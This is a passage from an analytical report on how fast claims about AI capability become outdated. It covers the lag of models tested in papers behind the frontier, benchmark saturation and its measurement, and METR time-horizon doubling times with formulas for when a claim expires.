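To separate this effect from researchers' choices, they calculated how the lag would have changed if researchers had kept testing the same mix of model families as in 2023. Suppose half of all papers test a discontinued family and half test one that gets a new release every quarter. The lag grows by one quarter per quarter for papers on the discontinued family and not at all for the others, so the average lag grows by half a quarter per quarter. If researchers gradually move to the updated family, the average grows more slowly.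 The difference between the two growth rates shows how much researchers have done to keep up.

With the actual 2023 mix, the lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 quarters by mid-2026. It really grew by 0.329. The share of the ageing that researchers offset by switching to newer models was therefore

1 − 0.329 ÷ 0.753 ≈ 56%

with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 65%. A share of 100% would have kept the lag constant, and 0% would mean that researchers had never changed the models they tested.

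### The missing test dates

The figure of 10.45 points depends heavily on a guess about when researchers ran their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor could get the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and only 18.4% of those gave a test date. For the rest, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the day the model came out if that was later. They chose 180 days because it is roughly the median time between submitting a paper and publishing it.

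A longer assumed delay makes the gap smaller, because it compares the tested model with the best model of an earlier date.

| Assumed days between test and publication | Median gap in ECI points | Growth in the gap per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 | 3.83 | 1.83 |

The gap exists and grows under every assumption, but its size varies by a factor of almost four. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points. That is close to the result for an assumed delay of a year, which suggests that an assumed delay of 180 days may be too short. Researchers need time to run and write up their tests, and the Oxford team published its results almost sixteen months after it finished collecting data. But papers that give dates may also differ from the rest in other ways.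 They are more common in medicine, where 28% of papers gave a date, than in coding, where 5% did, and researchers who record dates carefully may also choose their models more carefully.

The first row of the table uses a delay of zero, so it compares nearly every paper's model with the best model available on the day of publication, regardless of when the test took place. The median new paper therefore describes a model roughly 15 points behind the best one its readers could use. The 3.52-point figure better indicates how far behind researchers were when they did the work. Gringras and Salahshoor warn against treating the difference between such figures as the effect of peer review, since the rows cover slightly different sets of papers.

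Papers that mention only "ChatGPT" add more uncertainty. Gringras and Salahshoor treated these as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The full text of 189 of them named the model, and the assumption had made the gap look too large in 119 of those and too small in none. Correcting the 189 papers left the overall median at 10.45, but leaving out every paper with an unspecified "ChatGPT" lowered it to 7.49. Assuming instead that researchers had used the best model available in ChatGPT at the time lowered it to 2.21, though few probably did.

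### Old models or slow research

The model in the median randomised trial in medicine was 21 months old at publication, compared with three months in the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag more to the choice of model than to the long time it takes to plan, approve and run a trial.

They classed model families with a release since the start of 2024 as actively developed and the rest as discontinued. Among papers that named an actively developed family, randomised trials were only 0.02 quarters further behind than ordinary studies. They argue that these trials would also have lagged if slow research were the main cause. The main difference was that 62% of trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints.

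The argument is weaker than it looks. A team that chose GPT-3.5 in early 2023, when it was a normal choice, and published in 2025 would count as having picked a discontinued model, though the model became old because the trial was slow. Lag was also calculated as if each team had used the latest release available at publication, which hides delays within a model family. A trial that used the original GPT-4 in 2023 would be counted as using a version from 2024.

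Here too, some records mention ChatGPT without specifying the model, which probably makes some trials look more out of date than they were. Bin Tareaf and colleagues put ChatGPT in the same family as GPT-3.5, and 2,070 records named one or the other, with a median lag of eight quarters. Some of the researchers behind these records probably used a newer model inside ChatGPT, as happened in many of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor checked.

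The comparison among actively developed families also rests on only 22 trials, half of which named GPT-4. Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept that the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of slow research. Separating the two causes would require recording when each trial began and which models were available then. Both probably contribute, in unknown proportions.

Their suggestion is sound either way. They propose that researchers commit to the newest model available when they register a trial, and design the trial so that they can replace the model later. This would shorten the lag, but if the model changes during the trial, each version has fewer participants, and the researchers may be unable to tell which version caused the result.

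### Converting index points into months

A gap of 10.45 points means little to most readers, so it helps to express it as time. If the best score rises at a steady rate,

months behind = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

The table uses three rates. The rate of 8 points a year fits the period before April 2024, 12.5 is the average over most of the period Gringras and Salahshoor studied, and 14 fits the period since September 2024.

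| Gap | At 8 points a year | At 12.5 points a year | At 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.52 (papers that give a test date) | 5 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 10.45 (assuming a delay of 180 days) | 16 months | 10 months | 9 months |
| 12 (one model generation) | 18 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| 14.84 (assuming no delay) | 22 months | 14 months | 13 months |

The middle column suits the audit best because its papers and rate come from nearly the same years. The median paper was about ten months behind under the main assumption, and the gap grew by about four months a year.

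These are rough averages. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months since January 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would convert to almost seven months rather than four. A converted figure could easily be wrong by several months, so it makes sense to round it and give a range.

Some of the gap comes from testing a weaker model rather than an older one. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a cheaper version of GPT-4o, in July 2024. It scored 126.9, when the best model scored 130. A researcher who tested it on the day it came out would have been 3.1 points behind, or almost three months at the recent rate. Gringras and Salahshoor counted 4,014 papers in which researchers could have used a higher-scoring model from the same family, released within 90 days of the one they tested. Most of these papers involved GPT-3.5 Turbo and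 GPT-4, whose release dates only just fell within the 90 days.

At 14 points a year, the best score rises by about 11 points in 281 days, the median age in Iacono's audit. A model of that age would be about 11 points behind the best score if it had been the best when it came out, and further behind if it hadn't.

### What reruns would show

A result from an old model can still be true of new ones, as Gringras and Salahshoor point out. They recorded which models researchers had tested, but didn't repeat any of the tests. They also checked whether papers with negative conclusions about AI had used less capable models than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference (−0.29 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.79 to 0.20). It would therefore be wrong to dismiss the negative papers as a group for using worse models, although many of their conclusions might not hold for newer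 models.

The size of the gap is also a poor guide to whether a particular claim still holds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 2.4 ECI points more than GPT-5.5, which is about two months of progress. But Iacono lists gains that OpenAI reported between the two models, including 15.1 percentage points on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 11.0 on a test for health professionals. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the tests may not have been identical. Even so, a claim about computer use could go out of date after a small rise in the index, and a claim about a task that models already do well might still hold after a much larger one.

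The only way to find out whether an old result holds for current models is to repeat the test. A useful rerun would include the old model, if it is still available, and a current one, with the same questions, tools and marking for both. If the old model gets its original score and the new one does much better, the improvement comes from the model. If the old model also does much better than before, the new prompts or tools must explain part of the improvement. If both do badly, the rerun supports the original claim in a way that reasoning about the models' ages could not.

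The test setup needs as much care as the choice of model. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8%, they estimated the effect of nine downgrades, such as switching off reasoning or removing tools. Together, these lowered the estimated score to 9.9%. Only three of the nine estimates came from direct measurements on that test, and those three also involved a change of model, so the final figure is only illustrative. But it shows how someone could rerun an old test on the latest model and still greatly underestimate what the model can do.

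Few researchers rerun their tests. Only three of Iacono's 40 studies clearly repeated some of their work with a newer model, although 35 had tested at least one model that already had a successor. Repeating a set of exam questions may take an afternoon, but repeating the Oxford experiment would mean recruiting hundreds of people again. As a result, the findings about people that matter most to health ministries are the least likely to be retested.

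A random sample of reruns would give the general half-life that nobody has yet measured. Suppose researchers picked 100 claims from papers whose evidence was a year old, repeated the tests on current models and found that 70 still held. If claims fail at a constant rate, the half-life would be

12 months ÷ log₂(100 ÷ 70) ≈ 23 months

If only 40 claims held, the half-life would be about nine months. The sample would need enough claims of each type to estimate separate half-lives, and it would need to include claims about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated that just over half of abstracts make such claims. These general claims are the easiest to contradict with a newer model, and the odds that an abstract makes one have risen by about 23% a year.

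## Using benchmark saturation as a clock

Few researchers repeat their own studies, but developers run almost every new model on the same popular benchmarks, so the published scores show how quickly older results fall behind. A benchmark saturates when it no longer separates the best models from one another. The time from launch to saturation gives a rough idea of how long claims based on the benchmark stay useful.

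### Three ways a benchmark stops being useful

The simplest way for a benchmark to saturate is for models to answer nearly every question correctly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, some of which can take experts weeks. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the test saturated.

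Leading models can also become statistically indistinguishable while their scores are still low. GPT-5 Pro once held the Tier 4 record with 13%, one problem ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a lead that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* described as not statistically significant. The test had 48 private problems at the time, so two models near 13% would have needed to differ by about six problems for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A much better model can end this kind of tie. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

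Finally, a test can turn out to be flawed, or its answers can leak into models' training data. Both happened to SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing problems in real software. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the test was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the test's 500 problems, so a model that always wrote correct code might have scored only 84%. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 80.8%. Epoch AI rated the test "Flawed" in September 2026, more than six months after the audit.

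A developer's access to benchmark questions doesn't always raise its model's score. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch reported that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the withheld ones, the opposite of what a leak would produce.

A flaw or leak in a benchmark also casts doubt on scores published before anyone noticed it, so claims based on those scores may never have been sound. Earlier scores on a good benchmark remain a fair record even after it saturates.

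### Measuring saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks. They started with 190 tests that appeared in reports by major developers between January 2022 and November 2025, kept text-based ones with clear scoring rules and usable public results, and added a few others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60.

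Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the size of gap that chance could produce. For a test with n questions, a top score of s₁ and a fifth-best score of s₅, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n]

The gap divided by this error is R, and the index is

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five models have the same score and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high and one of at least 0.9 very high.

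MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, is a good example. OpenAI's o3 led with 99.2%, and Claude Opus 4 was fifth with 98.2%. The square root of 500 is about 22.4, so

SE = √[(0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018) ÷ 22.4] ≈ 0.0338

R = 0.010 ÷ 0.0338 ≈ 0.296

saturation index = exp(−0.296²) ≈ 0.92

MATH-500 counts as very highly saturated because its gap of one percentage point is less than a third of the standard error. Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 questions and a gap of 11.4 points, had a saturation index of only 0.22.

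This formula divides by √n instead of the n in the usual formula for a standard error. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their tests ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have looked unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. For MATH-500, dividing by n (500) instead of √n (22.4) lowers the index from 0.92 to 0.14, which counts as low.

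In a June 2026 revision, Akhtar and colleagues checked how much such choices mattered. Using n instead of √n kept the tests in a similar order (rank correlation 0.92) but left only 18.3% of them in the same category. Comparing the top three models instead of the top five left 48.3% in the same category. The index is therefore better for ranking tests by saturation than for counting how many are saturated, and a different formula could easily change the figure of 29 out of 60.

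The index also doesn't measure how close the scores are to full marks. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as a tie among the top models near the highest achievable score, and stagnation as a tie at lower scores. But they treat the best score so far as the highest achievable, so the leading model always counts as having reached it. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, had an index of 0.99 even though its top scores were only about 79%. Some of the 29 tests may therefore become useful again when better models arrive.

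When a benchmark counts as saturated depends on the definition. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, appeared in November 2023. In the results that Akhtar and colleagues collected up to late 2025, its top score was 87.7% and its fifth-best was 82.9%, which gives a saturation index of about 0.8. By that measure, the benchmark was already highly saturated after two years. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" only in May 2026.

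### Which benchmarks last longer

Akhtar and colleagues also found that, of the features they examined, a test's age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. Among tests less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference is modest, and the trend was not statistically significant on its own. The effect of the number of questions comes partly from the index's formula, because a test with more questions has a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same scores.

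Tests written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced tests of a similar age. One example was ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, has since verified that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version in July 2026, so expert design may have delayed saturation there but didn't prevent it.

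Several common precautions made no clear difference:

- **Private questions.** Tests that hid their questions were about as saturated as public ones. But only eight of the 60 were private, which is too few to rule out a useful effect, and secrecy may still help against leaks.
- **Open-ended answers.** Tests that required written answers did no better than multiple-choice tests.
- **More languages.** Multilingual tests looked less saturated, but they were also 16 months younger on average.
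- **Varied wording.** Tests that built their questions from templates were not significantly more saturated than the rest.

A test's popularity, measured by citations, also stopped mattering once the researchers allowed for its age.

The February and June versions of the study report the same main results but differ in some details. In February, Akhtar and colleagues counted a test as saturated only if "future improvements are not possible" on it. In June, they required only that the test could no longer detect further improvements, which is easier to check and allows for models that keep improving after a test is saturated. They also offered the formula in February for tests that allow several attempts at each question. In June, they limited it to simple averages such as accuracy and noted that other scores need their own estimate of error. The June version also adds the comparison of different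 formulas, so it is the better one to cite for the figure of 29.

### How long six well-known tests lasted

Akhtar and colleagues looked at each test at a single point in time, so they could not measure how long a test takes to saturate. The table instead tracks six well-known tests from launch.

| Benchmark | Launch | Early score | End or latest score | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8% | 87.7% by late 2025; Epoch AI called it saturated in May 2026 | 30 |
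| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2% | 80.8%; OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026 | 18 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 26% (August 2025) | 61.4% in September 2026 | 20, still open |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 84.6% in February 2026 | 11 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected set | 14 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% | 62.7% in September 2026, on the standard setup | 6, still open |

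Whether ARC-AGI-2 is saturated is debatable. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that its designers gave each puzzle to between two and ten members of the public, and that at least two of them solved it. A perfect score is therefore possible, and 84.6% leaves some room for improvement.

If we ignore the two open tests, the four finished ones lasted 11, 14, 18 and 30 months, with a median of 16. But Humanity's Last Exam had already lasted 20 months, longer than three of those four. Treating the open tests as censored takes this into account. ARC-AGI-3 leaves observation at month 6, so five tests remain when ARC-AGI-2 ends at month 11. The share still open at month 18 is

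4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 40%

It was 60% after month 14, so the median lifetime is 18 months, two months longer than before. Assuming a constant rate gives a similar answer. The six tests were under observation for 99 months in total and four ended, so the half-life is

ln 2 × 99 ÷ 4 ≈ 17 months

The newest scores in the table are from September 2026. More capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, came out later that autumn, so scores on the two open tests may have risen. If both were still open in December, they would have lasted 23 and 9 months, and the median would still be 18 months.

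Six tests are too few for a precise figure. Without GPQA, the median is 14 months whether we ignore the open tests or treat them as censored, and the constant-rate half-life is about 16 months. If we count ARC-AGI-3 as finished, as one of its two September scores would justify, the median is also 14 months. A range of 14 to 18 months is a fair summary for tests of this kind.

### Estimating when an open test will fill up

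Scores tend to rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top, so extending a straight line through them gives poor forecasts. A better method uses the log-odds of the score p:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

If the odds of a right answer grow by a constant percentage each month, the log-odds rise in a straight line. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose from 26% in August 2025 to 61.4% in September 2026. The log-odds rose from −1.05 to 0.46 in 13 months, or about 0.116 a month. A score of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, so at that rate it would take another 15 months:

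(2.20 − 0.46) ÷ 0.116 ≈ 15 months

That would be around December 2027. If some of the official answers are wrong, though, scores could level off well before 90%.

The same method shows how long the 26% figure in the International AI Safety Report's first Key Update was useful. One of the proposed signals for an update was a rise by half, to 39%. At this rate, the figure would have reached that level after about five months, in January 2026, before the second full Report came out.

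ARC-AGI-3 offers a small test of the method. ARC Prize reported a best score of 0.50% in March 2026 and 30.16% on 24 July. Extending the linear trend in log-odds to 3 September gives 66%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% that day. One close forecast is weak evidence, especially over six weeks, but extending a linear trend in the raw percentages would have given only about 40%.

### Why famous tests are a biased sample

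Designers usually build a new test to be just too hard for current models, because they learn little from a test that every model passes or that none will pass for decades. Scores on four of the six tests in the table started at 33% or less within weeks of launch, and on three of those they started at 5% or less. The tests' lifetimes therefore measure how long models take to go from barely managing a kind of task to mastering it, not how long a typical claim about AI lasts.

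These tests also tend to have short answers that a computer can mark, which makes it easier for developers to train models for similar tasks. Epoch AI argues that reasoning tests can no longer combine text-only questions, easy marking and tasks that experts could finish within hours. Tests that drop one of these features may last longer. When Epoch's staff photographed the parts of an IKEA product and asked models which step of the manual first used each part, the best models scored only around 40%.

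Estimates of how quickly benchmarks saturate depend heavily on which benchmarks are sampled. With a constant half-life of 18 months, only about 10% would remain unsaturated after five years, but Akhtar and colleagues found that about 45% of benchmarks more than five years old were not highly saturated. Some of these may really have lasted longer, while others may only look unsaturated because, as the researchers point out, many leaderboards have not been updated with recent models.

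When models get close to the maximum score on a test, designers replace it with a harder one, and the process starts again. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty from 652 still open. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had come close to the maximum score on FrontierMath Tier 4, scored 3%. A report that quoted only one of these results could make the model look either almost perfect or almost useless at mathematics.

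### When the test changes

A benchmark score can change without any change in the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the company turned on two extra settings. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other condensed long histories so that the model could keep playing. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's setup.

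A harness is the software around a model that passes it each task and manages its memory. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. The standard score is better for comparing developers, because every model gets the same setup, but the higher score is better evidence of what OpenAI's customers could achieve with the model. By the higher score, ARC-AGI-3 was saturated six months after its launch.

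The choice of which results to publish can also hide progress. According to its note, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, while Astra's run on the standard harness cost about $26,000. The leaderboard also counts unfinished tasks as wrong, so a low score may partly reflect technical failures.

Corrections to the questions make comparisons harder still. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed seven, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The early score of 5% and the later 97.6% therefore come from different versions of the test. Most of the rise must still be real, because even if the original model had deserved credit for all 12 corrected problems, it would have solved only about a third of the new set.

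Epoch had already changed some scores in January after finding issues with two Tier 4 problems. One issue was a marking error, so Epoch could re-mark the old answers. Epoch also warns that its results may differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI may have used a better harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. An assessment that quotes a benchmark score should therefore give the benchmark version, the harness and who ran the test, as well as the model and date.

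### What saturation makes out of date

A claim about the best current score on a benchmark usually goes out of date long before the benchmark is saturated. Once the top models' scores are too close to separate, a ranking based on them no longer shows which model is best.

Benchmark saturation is a much weaker guide to whether claims about real work are out of date. In the Oxford experiment on medical advice, the models nearly always identified a relevant condition when the researchers tested them alone, but people who used them did no better than people who didn't. A newer model could get a perfect score when tested alone and still not help users any more than the older ones did.

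Even on simple tasks, a high average score can hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related questions. Much of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. The lower figure is more useful to someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised.

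Models can also reach the right answer by a method the test's author didn't expect. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Jay Pantone, a mathematician who wrote two Tier 4 problems that models solved, judged the solutions valid but noted that they relied on numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Such solutions are weaker evidence that the models could do the mathematics he meant to test.

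Saturation can still mean that models have mastered a task, if the benchmark was a good one. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in slides on their study, warn that the worst case is saturation on a benchmark with known flaws, because it creates false confidence that a question about capability has been settled. They add that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulations may be especially vulnerable, since officials often can't update them as fast as the benchmarks go out of date. A regulator relying on a saturated benchmark would see scores stop rising and might wrongly conclude that progress had stopped.

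Replacing the test solves that problem, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. On FrontierSWE v2, a newer coding test, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. These scores are lower than the 80.8% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on SWE-bench Verified, but only because the tests differ. To link the two sets of scores, researchers would have to run some of the same models on both tests, preferably before the old one saturates.

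## Using the doubling of task length as a clock

The time horizon measures models from different years on the same scale, the time that skilled people need for a task, so they are easier to compare. If the best horizon grows at a steady rate, readers can use that rate to work out how long a claim about task length will stay accurate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit group in Berkeley, California. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The method has five steps:

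1. Researchers collect tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering and AI research. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 16 hours.
2. People with the relevant skills attempt the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the average time of their successful attempts.
3. Each model attempts every task around eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
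4. The researchers fit a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
5. They plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fit a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in step 4 is a logistic curve, so it is a straight line in log-odds, the scale used earlier to project benchmark scores. For a task of length L and a model with a horizon of H,

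log-odds of success = b × log₂(H ÷ L)

where b is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. When L equals H, the log-odds are zero and the success rate is 50%.

GPT-5 makes a good example. METR first put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, figures that the LessWrong user tdo (2025) quoted in *tdko's Shortform*. The longer horizon is about 2.45 doublings of the shorter one, and 80% success has log-odds of 1.39, so b is 1.39 ÷ 2.45, or about 0.57. The curve then gives these success rates:

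| Time a person needs | GPT-5's expected success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

GPT-5 therefore fails some tasks shorter than its horizon of about two hours, including about one in nine ten-minute tasks, and completes some longer ones, including about a quarter of those that take a person a full working day.

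### How the doubling time has changed

Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They added that growth might have sped up since 2024, but they had data on few models from that period.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised version that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and remeasured 14 models. The table compares the doubling times, with 95% confidence intervals where METR gave them.

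| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two columns cover mostly the same models, so the new tasks account for much of the difference between them. The horizon of one November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while that of Claude Opus 4.5, released two years later, rose from 289 minutes to 320. Between those two models, the horizon grew 34-fold on the old tasks, doubling every 147 days, and 89-fold on the new ones, doubling every 116 days.

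Equal numbers of doublings may not represent equal amounts of progress either. For example, if 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could raise a model's time horizon by nearly four doublings. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a critique that fits new statistical models to METR's public data, also questions how useful time horizons are as a measure of capability.

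Even so, most of the speed-up is probably real. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gave rounded horizons for several leading models:

- 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023)
- 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024)
- 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025)
- 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026)

The horizon doubled about every 190 days between the first two models, every 113 days between o1 and GPT-5, and every 91 days between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

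Later estimates cluster around four months. MIT Technology Review used that figure in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). ECI scores suggest a similar pace. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days. Four months is therefore a reasonable central estimate. The 89-day figure is based on fewer models, and METR gave no confidence interval for it.

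The seven-month figure was out of date within about a year as a description of the current pace. Anyone who wrote in 2025 that the time horizon "doubles every seven months" was using it that way, and METR published faster estimates ten months after the original paper. The figure is still right for the whole period since 2019, for which the revised estimate is 197 days.

### Two formulas for when a claim expires

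A horizon that doubles every T days grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t days. The rule used earlier to time update signals follows from this, and it also shows when a stated horizon goes out of date:

time until the figure is wrong by a factor of k = T × log₂(k)

This formula doesn't use the current horizon, so it works even if the stated figure was badly measured, as long as the doubling time is right. The table gives the results in months. The 207-day row is the original seven-month estimate, which ranges from 196 to 212 days depending on the version of the data.

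| Doubling time | Too low by a factor of 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 4.0 | 6.8 | 13.6 | 22.6 |
| 131 days | 2.5 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 14.3 |
| 120 days | 2.3 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 13.1 |
| 89 days | 1.7 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 9.7 |

If the horizon doubles every four months, the latest figure in an annual report will be too low by a factor of about eight when the next edition comes out.

The second formula is for claims that models can't do tasks of some length L. If the horizon today is H, it has to grow by a factor of L ÷ H to reach L, which gives

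time until the claim expires = T × log₂(L ÷ H)

The next table applies this to a horizon of 12 hours, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The task lengths come from *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a software economics paper that projects when METR's trend will reach a working week (40 hours), month (167 hours) and year (2,000 hours).

| Doubling time | Months until a 40-hour horizon | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
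|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 12 | 26 | 50 |
| 131 days | 7 | 16 | 32 |
| 120 days | 7 | 15 | 29 |
| 89 days | 5 | 11 | 22 |

At four months per doubling, the claim that models can't do a week's work would have become false around the start of September 2026. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, later estimated that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is close to the projection, but Todd converted the estimate from Anthropic's internal capability index, so it isn't an independent measurement.

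Unlike the first formula, this one depends on H, which is much less certain than the doubling time. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 120 days, the claim that models can't do a month's work would stay true for 20 months if H is 5 hours, but for five months if H is 66 hours.

Part of this uncertainty comes from the estimates of how long each task takes a human. ErnestScribbler (2026), an analyst who posts on LessWrong, tested their effect in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR treats these times as exact, although some tasks had only a few successful human attempts and others had none. If all the times were wrong by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

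An error that affects all the task times equally raises or lowers every model's horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. At 120 days per doubling, an error of a factor of 2.3 moves a claim's expiry date by about five months, whether the claim was due to last one year or three. The effect of an error in the doubling time itself grows with the length of the forecast. The ranges given for the projections in *The Customer Is the Builder* reflect only the choice of models and leave out the uncertainty in METR's tasks, so the true ranges must be wider.

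The formula also overstates how long the claim "no model can do this" stays true. A single success disproves that claim, but the horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so by the formula, models would reach eight-hour tasks seven months later. But the curve suggests that GPT-5 could already complete about a quarter of those tasks. The formula works better for the claim that models usually fail at such tasks.

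### Testing the second formula on past models

Suppose somebody wrote in February 2025 that AI systems usually fail at tasks that take a person a full working day. The leading model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about 60 minutes. Eight hours is three doublings of that:

207 days × log₂(480 ÷ 60) = 621 days, or about 20 months

On the seven-month trend, the claim should have lasted until autumn 2026, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours by a wide margin within 12 months. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, had come out two months earlier with a horizon about half as long, so the best horizon probably passed eight hours between December 2025 and February 2026.

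| Doubling time | Predicted life of the claim | Actual life |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 20 months | 10 to 12 months |
| 131 days | 13 months | 10 to 12 months |
| 120 days | 12 months | 10 to 12 months |
| 89 days | 9 months | 10 to 12 months |

The middle rows come closest, but nobody could have used the 131-day or 89-day estimates in February 2025, because METR calculated them from models that came out later. The first row is the fair test, and its prediction was about nine months too long. By July 2025, METR was already saying in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. A careful author might have done better by using a range of four to seven months, which would have predicted a life of 12 to 21 months. The true answer was at or just below the short end of that prediction.

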